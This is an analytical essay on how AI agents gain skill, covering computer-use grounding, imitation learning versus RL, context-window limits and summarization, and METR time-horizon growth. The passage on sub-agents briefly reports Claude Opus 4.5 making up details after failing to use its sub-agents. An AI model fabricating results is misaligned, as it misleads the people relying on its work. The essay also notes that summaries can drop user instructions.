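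Icons are harder because their appearance may not show what they do. For example, a virtual instrument in the NorthCUA training data has a "Legato Slide" button that shows only a small symbol. The developers matched the button with its description in the instrument's manual and used that to write an instruction. They used their grounding examples, about 40,000 in total, in mid-training.

The table pairs general-purpose models with computer-use models of the same size. ScreenSpot-Pro tests models on small controls in professional software, and OSWorld-G tests them on instructions about screens like those in OSWorld. NorthCUA-Mini's OSWorld-G score is the best of three runs.

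| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 50.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 55.3% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| NorthCUA-Mini, before RL | 92.4% | 87.9% |

The OpenCUA and NorthCUA developers had used only supervised training at this point, so their RL can't explain these gains. But when the control named in the instruction was not on the screen, even NorthCUA-Pro recognized this only 76% of the time.

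Better grounding (knowing where to click) explains only part of the rise in OSWorld scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and a smaller model, OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B, scored almost the same on OSWorld-G, a grounding test (46.5% and 45.7%). But Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed only 3.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, while OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B completed 23.0%. The smaller model had trained on recordings of whole tasks, which evidently taught it something besides grounding.

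The comparison also shows that multiplying per-step success rates can underestimate success on a whole task. At 46% accuracy, six clicks in a row would all land only about 1% of the time, far below 23%. But the targets in the grounding test are probably harder than most, some actions are keystrokes, and an agent can often repeat a misplaced click.

### Learning from recordings of people

OpenCUA trained agents to imitate people using computers. Annotators recorded themselves doing more than 22,000 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging about 19 steps each. The software reduced thousands of small mouse movements to single actions and paired each action with the screenshot just before it. For clicks, it used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already on the button would have revealed where to click.

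A model learned surprisingly little from about 27,000 demonstrations containing only screenshots and actions, scoring 4.4% on OSWorld. A model trained on the same amount of data with written reasoning added to each step scored 18.5%. The demonstrators had recorded only what they did, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning afterwards. It compared the screen before and after each action, pointed out mistakes and explained the next step. As in GLM-5's training, the mistakes stayed in the data but the model did not learn to imitate them.

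Wang and colleagues then applied a larger version of this recipe to Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. Its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 5.0% to 45.0% without RL. But the training data also included 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced with a separate grounding model. Both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been trained with RL, so some of OpenCUA's ability may have come indirectly from that training.

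Developers can also record human reasoning. Annotators for UI-TARS-2, a computer-use model from ByteDance, spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). The developers had earlier tried to add the reasoning afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. Some annotators were experts, and others were novices who worked out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Recordings of novices could supply the failed attempts and corrections that ordinary web pages leave out.

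Imitation seems able to teach checking as well. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must identify which exam papers five photographed questions came from. Before SFT on long tasks, NorthCUA-Mini accepted a paper because it covered a similar topic. Afterwards, it matched the exact wording of the statistical test, rejected a question worth 15 marks when it needed one worth 22, and found the right paper in the Trash folder. Its score rose from 10% to full credit, and it made about half as many decisions. This is a single pair of runs with slightly different settings, so it only illustrates the change.

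### Scores before and after RL

The table shows how scores changed in systems that used imitation, RL or both. ComputerRL and UI-TARS-2 report results on OSWorld, and the others on OSWorld-Verified. The systems also use different tools, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. For NorthCUA, the first column gives the score of Alibaba's released Qwen3.5 model of the same size, which may not be the exact starting checkpoint.

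| System | Before desktop training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | none used |
| ComputerRL, with Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2% | 31.9% | 45.8% |
| UI-TARS-2 | not given | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| NorthCUA-Nano (9 billion parameters) | 41.8% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| NorthCUA-Mini (35 billion) | 54.5% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| NorthCUA-Pro (397 billion) | 62.2% | 85.9% | 88.6% |

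RL contributed most in ComputerRL, where it added almost 14 points, compared with 17 from imitation. The gain was especially large on tasks involving several programs, where imitation raised the success rate from 3.3% to 10.8% and RL then raised it to 27.2%. This fits the intermediate view that earlier training supplies the parts and RL teaches the model to combine them.

ComputerRL is not a clean test of learning to use a screen, because its agents could call functions as well as click, and Qwen2.5-14B is a text-only model that presumably worked from a text description of the screen. The RL came in two rounds. Progress stalled after the first because the agent's behavior had become too uniform. Lai and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a varied set of its own successful attempts. That left the score almost unchanged, at 41.5%, but it let the second round of RL raise the score further.

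Most of NorthCUA's improvement came from mid-training and SFT. SFT used only about 3,000 long trajectories but added between 7 and 15 points to the scores after mid-training. RL then added 2 to 3 points at every model size, which removed about a fifth of NorthCUA-Pro's remaining failures. The pattern is the same on OSWorld 2.0, where scores are far from the maximum, so limited room for improvement doesn't seem to explain RL's small gains. On that benchmark, SFT raised NorthCUA-Pro's rate of full completion from 9.3% to 27.3%, and RL raised it to 30.6%. SFT raised NorthCUA-Mini's rate from 2.8% to 18.5%, and RL did not change it.

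The starting model mattered more than RL did. Even with RL, NorthCUA-Nano scored lower on OSWorld-Verified than NorthCUA-Mini did before RL. But the RL was fairly modest, with about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. The developers also chose tasks that the SFT model passed only some of the time, which favors making existing skills more reliable over teaching new ones.

UI-TARS-2 gained 4.5 points on OSWorld even though its RL on graphical interfaces took place mostly in web browsers. On AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, its score rose from 64.6% to 73.3%. Practice in one kind of interface seems to have helped in others. The developers averaged the weights of several models trained separately with RL, so it's hard to tell which training produced the gains.

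RL on simple browser games gave mixed results. On the puzzle Free-the-key, the SFT version of UI-TARS-2 scored zero and the RL version scored 0.7, compared with 5.5 for people. On Infinity-Loop, the score rose from 1.6 to 6.1 after RL, close to the human 6.6. On Gem-11, it fell from 84.9 to 63.9. ByteDance attributes the plateaus on some games to "a reasoning ceiling imposed by the starting backbone". A poor reward or training method could also cause a plateau, so repeating the same RL with a stronger starting model would test ByteDance's explanation.

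Results from repeated attempts suggest that some of RL's gains are improvements in reliability. OpenCUA-72B, which had no RL, went from 45.0% with one attempt to 53.2% with three. That increase is larger than the gain from RL on OSWorld in either UI-TARS-2 or NorthCUA. A smaller OpenCUA model went from 18.4% to 39.2% with 16 attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the variation to slips, such as forgetting to click Save, and to the agent taking different routes. For example, it sometimes reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut and sometimes went through the history menu, which took many more steps. A direct test would be to give the same model many attempts before and after RL.

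### When imitation contains trial and error

The 4.5-point gain from RL in the table probably understates what RL contributed to UI-TARS-2 over the whole project. ByteDance trained the model in repeated cycles. After each round of RL, the model produced new trajectories, and ByteDance added the successful ones to the SFT data for the next cycle. The 43.0% score before RL comes from the last cycle, so the SFT model had already learned by imitating trajectories from earlier RL-trained versions.

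NorthCUA's demonstrations also came partly from trial and error, but without RL. On tasks that no ordinary attempt had solved, the developers saved the state of the computer whenever an agent reached a milestone, then let further attempts continue from there. They also had agents write down what they learned. In one attempt to build a sales dashboard, an agent set the chart option "Vertical" to true and got horizontal bars. The next agent received revised notes with an instruction to set it to false. A script checked the finished work before a trajectory could become a demonstration.

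An agent can therefore discover something by acting in an environment and pass it on through SFT. This supports the idea that practice in live environments supplies what web text lacks, but not the narrower claim that RL teaches the skill, because here the agent made its discoveries using search, written notes and a reliable check.

### Missing from pretraining, but not necessarily from RL

OpenCUA gained 40 points from supervised training alone, so the early models' weakness does not show that RL supplied the whole skill. A weak starting model shows at most that later training added something, which could have come from grounding data, recorded tasks, written reasoning or RL.

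Even the claim that the skill was missing after pretraining is less certain than it seems, because the weak models from 2024 and 2025 were finished or instruction-tuned models, not base models. Their low scores may also partly reflect the interface, since GPT-4o more than doubled its score when it could call functions. But the interface cannot fully explain the low scores, because grounding improved greatly with supervised data, and a more convenient interface would not teach a model what an unlabelled icon does.

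These results are fairly strong evidence that ordinary pretraining does not set the limit on what a desktop agent can eventually do, but much weaker evidence against the broader claim that all the training before RL sets it. In NorthCUA, most of the improvement came before RL, as we would expect if the broader claim were true. ComputerRL's results fit that claim less well, especially on tasks that involve several programs.

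These systems cannot show whether RL on desktop control would stall without recorded demonstrations, because all of those that used RL trained on demonstrations first. Newer recipes tend to follow the same order. For instance, *CUA-Lite* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5.5's trajectories before applying GRPO.

Starting RL directly from a model like Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct would be a better test, and its 5% success rate does not rule that out. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, about a third of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success. More likely, it completes a few easy tasks fairly often and the rest almost never, so the result would depend on whether practice on the easy tasks helped it learn the others.

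## Context length as a limit on long tasks

The context window (how much text a model can attend to at once) is the easiest to measure of the resources that earlier training might determine, and developers mostly set it before RL begins. If an average turn adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, commands and output, a 300-turn task produces 450,000 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window, the longest that GLM-5 reached in mid-training, would fill it after 133 turns.

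### How developers set the length

Attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, does not itself account for token order, so models need a position encoding. Most current open models rotate each token's internal vectors by angles proportional to its position, which makes the comparison of two tokens depend on the distance between them. A model trained on 8,000-token sequences has had no training on tokens 30,000 apart and usually handles them badly. Developers therefore rescale the positions. To reach 32,000 tokens, they can divide every position by four, which brings the angles back into the range used in training. This also shrinks the encoded distance between neighboring tokens, so the model needs further training on long documents to adjust, which can be done during mid-training.

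Memory is the other constraint. To avoid recomputing the whole record for every new token, the model stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in every layer. The size of this key-value cache is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

A 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128, and 2 bytes per number needs about 262,000 bytes of key-value cache per token. The 450,000-token record therefore needs 118 gigabytes, almost twice as much as the model's weights. A GRPO group of eight such attempts would need nearly a terabyte. With a 32,000-token window, each attempt needs only about 8 gigabytes.

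The model also has to read the cache on every turn. Over the 300 turns, it reloads about 67 million tokens of stored history, even counting only one read per turn. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) identifies these reads as by far the largest cost of long agent sessions. According to *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), more efficient forms of attention typically require training a model from scratch, so the decision to use them again comes before RL.

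### Usable length is shorter than the window

A model's advertised window is the most text it accepts, but performance often falls well before the input reaches that length. Yu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a one-million-token window on questions whose answers lay in a few passages among many irrelevant ones. It answered 60% correctly at 7,000 tokens, 50% at 112,000, 9% at 448,000 and none at 896,000. *CORVUS* (2026) cites evidence that longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when the model retrieves everything it needs.

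Planted passages are a poor substitute for an agent's own record, which consists of commands, results and decisions that depend on each other. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, therefore built 15 agent tasks in which they could vary the amount of material without changing the instructions. In one, the agent collects final-exam details from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. Adding courses and irrelevant emails lengthens the material. A script checks the result, and each figure below comes from 75 runs.

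| Model | Window | 8K of material | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96% | 84% | 65% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72% | 60% | 52% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64% | 40% | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 79% | 61% | 45% | 11% | 7% |

Part of the decline for Claude and DeepSeek comes from overflow, because the scaffold cut off the oldest text when the record outgrew the context window. Overflow can't explain Gemini's decline, because its trajectories averaged 101,000 tokens when it had 128,000 tokens of material to read, and its window is about ten times the length of those trajectories. Zeng and colleagues found that agents often stopped looking too soon. In one run, the agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match, and stopped without checking the rest.

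RL might be able to train an agent not to stop at the first page, so the models' failures in *LOCA-bench* are only partly evidence that context length is a fixed limit. The longer versions of the tasks also involve more work, since a spreadsheet of 40 exams offers more chances for a mistake than one of five. When GPT-5.2 could write scripts that called the tools and returned only the final result, its success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 39% to 49%.

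*AgentLongBench* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy as agent episodes get longer. It concludes that length alone does not explain the drop, because at the same total length, models did worse when the answer was inside dense tool output. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate length from the number of steps by giving nine models the same operations with either a full or a shortened history. Success fell faster with the shortened history. Mittal's evidence is weak because the tasks were artificial, most of the models were small or old, and the paper's text doesn't always match its data. For example, the text describes eight models as near-perfect on the shortest agent task, but the scores show seven.

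### Getting by with a small window

The simplest way to save space in the context is to delete old tool output, since the agent can usually run a command or open a file again. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that hiding old output halved the cost of a software agent, and that the agent solved about as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as it did when a model wrote summaries instead.

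Nguyen and colleagues went further with a program that condenses the record when it reaches a set length. It drops tool results longer than 500 characters, shortens each old command to its name and main arguments, and trims old reasoning to 300 characters, but keeps the task description and the latest turns in full. The next time the record fills up, the program discards the condensed block instead of condensing it again.

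With its full window, Kimi K2.6 solved 59% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. With this method, it solved 61% at limits of both 32,000 and 16,000 tokens, and 50% at 8,000. The runs at the two larger limits cost about half as much as the full-window run, or a little more. The 2-point gain is within the variation between runs, but the result shows that these tasks rarely require more than 16,000 tokens in context at once. With written summaries instead, the model solved 55% at the 16,000-token limit.

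Most products use summaries to continue past the context limit. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarize its progress, clears the record, and restarts from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behavior, triggering it at limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, the GPT models restarted 15 to 28 times per run on average, which implies runs of roughly two million tokens or more. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have million-token windows, barely changed with the limit. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on paper replication at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

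The sample was small, with three papers, two programs and two runs of each. It also can't show where the ability to work from summaries came from, since developers now include compaction in training. For instance, Cursor has its coding model summarize its own work during RL.

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. In *LOCA-bench*, which gave each model 75 runs, a tool for this raised Gemini 3 Flash from 16 successes to 23 and GPT-5.2 from 29 to 33, but DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 8 to 6. Sub-agents, which do part of the task in their own context windows and report back, can be harder to use well. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27% in a scaffold that offered them, down from 34%. In some runs, it started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and eventually made up some of the details.

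### Training agents to manage their own context

These failures suggest that managing context is partly a skill. If RL can teach that skill, an agent could learn to do longer tasks with the same context window.

MemAgent is the most extreme example, although its task is reading rather than acting. The model has an 8,000-token window and reads a document in 5,000-token pieces. After each piece, it rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and it answers the question from the final memory alone. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on documents of about 60,000 tokens, using a variant of GRPO that scores the final answer and applies that score to every memory update. The trained model answered 81% of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 72% at 3.5 million, more than 400 times its window. A version of the same model with a million-token window scored 62% at 7,000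 tokens and zero at 896,000.

Without RL, the same memory procedure helped, but accuracy still fell substantially as documents got longer. The comparison with the million-token model is less fair, because only MemAgent had trained on questions of the same kind as the test. MemAgent also gets the question before it starts reading, so it can search for relevant information, whereas an agent repairing software often finds out what matters only later.

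In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to split up their own work. The agent can open a branch with instructions for a subtask, such as finding where a function is defined. When it returns, the scaffold removes everything from the branch except a short report. They trained the agents using GRPO, with penalties for letting the main record fill more than half the context window, doing work in a branch that does not belong there, and making failed tool calls.

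On BrowseComp-Plus, this training raised a 36-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token window from 42% to 62%. Most of that gain was probably not specific to managing context, since ordinary GRPO added 14 to 16 points with the same window whether the agent could branch, write summaries, or do neither. The penalties added about 5 points more and had a clearer effect on how the agent worked. Under ordinary GRPO, the main record grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000, and fewer runs finished within the limit. With the penalties, it shrank to 8,000, and 94% of runs finished. The trained agent also used 33 branches on average when it had to answer 50 questions in one session, although it had never used more than 10 in training.

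Training an agent on its own summaries is less stable than ordinary RL. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a summary determines what the agent sees afterwards, so each change in how the agent writes summaries also changes the situations it has to learn from. Some developers avoid this problem by not training the agent to write summaries. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for search agents that may make hundreds of tool calls per question, leaves the summary tokens out of the update. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to write the summaries and uses RL only to teach the agent to continue from them. For a 30-billion-parameter agent with a 32,000-token window, summaries without further training raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.8% to 16.0%, and RL training then raised it to 18.3%.

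In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that summary quality matters a great deal. Keeping the same acting model but replacing the one that wrote the summaries raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 55.5%. They therefore train one model to both act and write the summaries. Each attempt is divided into working segments and summaries, and the final pass or fail determines the reward for all of them, with a discount for those further from the end. The smaller of their two models scored 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the training update included the summaries and 12.4% when it didn't. Zhipu has since used the method in training GLM-5.2.

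A pass or fail at the end is still a vague signal about a summary written 100 turns earlier. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct one. A good summary, they argue, should lead the agent to act as it would have with the full record. If *h* is the full record and *h̃* the shortened one, the distortion is

D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃) ‖ π(· | h) )

summed over the tokens of the actions that follow. The training rewards summaries with low distortion. It also teaches the model, when it sees only the summary, to choose the actions it would have chosen with the full record.

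These studies allow a direct test of the ceiling because each also ran the same model with a longer context window. In every study, the short-window agents could branch or summarize.

| Study, with short and long window | Test | Short, no RL | Short, after RL | Long, no RL | Long, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 32K and 327K | BrowseComp-Plus | 42.0% | 62.0% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
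| | SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Li and colleagues, 80K and 160K | SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 66.4% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 32K and 128K | BrowseComp-Plus | 40.7% | 62.8% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 45.8% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 55.5% |

In all six comparisons, the short-window agent after RL did better than the untrained agent with the long window. Against a long-window agent that also had RL, it won four times and lost twice. These wins are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues allowed the short-window agent up to 320,000 tokens in total and the long-window agent only 160,000, and in the study by Sun and colleagues the short-window agent led on SWE-bench by three tasks out of 500. Jiang and colleagues gave both agents the same total, and the long-window agent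 still did better on software repair.

On these tasks, RL seems able to make up for most of the disadvantage of a context window four to ten times shorter. This is good evidence against the prediction that performance falls at a length RL cannot change. A shorter window still hurts performance, but training can reduce the effect.

Earlier training probably still determines which models can learn this. In the *ReSum* experiments, Wu and colleagues also tried MEM1, a more demanding method in which the agent keeps rewriting its own memory. It worked with their 30-billion-parameter model, but training collapsed with the smaller ones. Pretraining also covers summarizing well, and summaries already help many agents even without extra training. RL seems to teach the agent which details it will need later, which is closer to improving an existing skill than to creating a new one.

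### What summaries leave out

Training cannot make a summary keep everything. *KVMem* (2026) argues that because a summary is shorter than the record, some different records must produce the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, the agent cannot answer it from the summary. In practice, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers and exceptions to general rules tend to disappear first. For example, a summary may record that a test is slow but lose the 40-second limit it has to meet.

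Agents can often recover such details by looking again, which is why Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks compaction-friendly. The goal stays the same, the work is on disk, and in the research benchmarks the agent can repeat a search. The scores in the table may therefore overstate how well these methods would work when information appears only once, as in a conversation with a user.

Summaries can omit rules the agent is supposed to follow. The program-rebuilding task prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting a version derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Saving the full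 record to a file did not improve task scores, and an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to look for it there.

A scaffold can protect the original instructions by copying them unchanged into every new window, as *CliffCompaction* and *RECAP* do. It's harder to protect a remark that a user makes at turn 80 and that becomes important at turn 250. RL may not help, because most of these methods reward only the finished task. If a user asks the agent to leave a certain file alone and no test checks whether it did, a summary that omits the instruction earns the same reward as one that keeps it.

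## Whether task horizons grew faster with reasoning models

If RL teaches new skills, the length of task that agents can finish should have grown faster once developers expanded RL. They did so with reasoning models, which they train with RL to write long reasoning before answering or acting. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024. METR's time horizons measure this length for models from before and after that date, and nearly every analysis finds faster growth afterwards. The size of the increase in growth is much less certain, and so is whether it began with reasoning models.

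### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

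An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The formula in a March 2026 note by METR (2026) is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

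Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits all three results exactly, since 1/(1 + 15/60) is 0.8 and 1/(1 + 240/60) is 0.2. The agent's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, close to METR's original estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model released a year later had a 50% horizon of four hours, the horizon would have doubled twice, or once every six months.

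The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and results on individual tasks vary. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon can grow because a model starts solving tasks it always failed or because it becomes reliable on tasks it sometimes solved, and the number doesn't distinguish the two.

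### From seven months to under four

METR's March 2025 paper found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The last column of the table shows the new doubling times as growth per year.

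| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

With both sets of tasks, growth is faster for later starting dates, whereas a constant growth rate would give about the same figure in every row. In version 1.1, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. With the original tasks, the interval is 129 to 211 days, which includes it.

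Starting the trend in 2024 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because that is near the end of a slow period. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had only reached about 5 minutes in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, but some of that rapid growth may have been catching up after the slow period.

The speed-up also looked modest at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time of task horizons at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in RL might raise horizons to eight hours by then, several times what GPT-5 achieved. Instead, progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before, without very large jumps.

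The estimates then rose quickly. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast that month, described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), was 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had very few tasks the model could not do. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

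*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth per year, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Version 1.1 reported a shorter doubling time of 89 days, but the tasks and models differ, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown. As a rough check, going from one hour in February 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.8 doublings, or one about every four months.

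### One trend or two

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more directly whether progress changed with reasoning models. It uses four measures: METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, a general index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which for METR's horizons means a constant doubling time. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest. A third could bend once, at whatever date fitted best, and the other five steepened smoothly. The most extreme of these five was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

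A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the error of its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a few observations changed which curve did best.

On three of the four measures, including METR's horizons, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best. Reasoning models scored higher from the start, and their line rose two to three times as fast. For METR's horizons, that means their doubling time was a third to a half as long as that of non-reasoning models.

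This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it changed when reasoning models arrived. Most reasoning models are newer than most other models, so their line would also be steeper if progress had been speeding up gradually. Several of the smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. The initial jump is more informative, because gradual acceleration would not by itself make a reasoning model better than an ordinary model released at the same time. But "reasoning model" is an imprecise label. Developers began using more RL, longer written reasoning and more computing power per answer within the same few months, and Epoch AI's data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

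The three measures are also less independent than they look, since they score many of the same models and mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields are easy to train on with RL because programs can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, since a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their RL on working under such constraints. If so, reasoning models improved fastest on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, which fits Ord's view that RL brings fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

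A single change in late 2024 may not fully explain the acceleration either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Reasoning models had been available for a year by October 2025, so their arrival can't explain this second speed-up by itself. The estimate covers one developer and relies on Epoch AI's general index rather than on time horizons, which may be why METR's horizon estimates show no obvious change at that date.

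### Errors in the task lengths

The recent horizon estimates depend on long tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. For tasks with both an estimate and measured times, METR found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single timed attempt can be off by a factor of three.

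These errors probably make the best models look better than they are. When lengths are this uncertain, METR has likely overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no error. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but the size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

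A few tasks can also change a horizon estimate a lot. Excluding METR's public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise in the estimates.

The table shows several such changes to the analysis. METR calculated either the horizons or the percentages used to derive them. The doubling times are simple calculations from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 346 days earlier. The changes should affect that horizon much less.

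| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours | 97 days |
| The same β for every model | 8.4 hours | 113 days |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours | 143 days |

All of these are faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. Growth at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of 3.4 hours, below its 95% interval. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the difference could be due to large errors, with its horizon estimated too low and Opus 4.6's too high. That seems unlikely, because both models attempted largely the same tasks, and errors in the tasks tend to move both estimates in the same direction.

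ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

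Doubling times are more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, their times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

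An error that affects only the longest tasks matters more for recent growth than for the long-run trend. If the latest horizon should be half as long, correcting it removes one of about 14 doublings since GPT-2, but one of fewer than four since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limitations that errors on the longest tasks could lead it to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. Errors should hardly affect its long-run trend, because that trend covers such a large range of task lengths.

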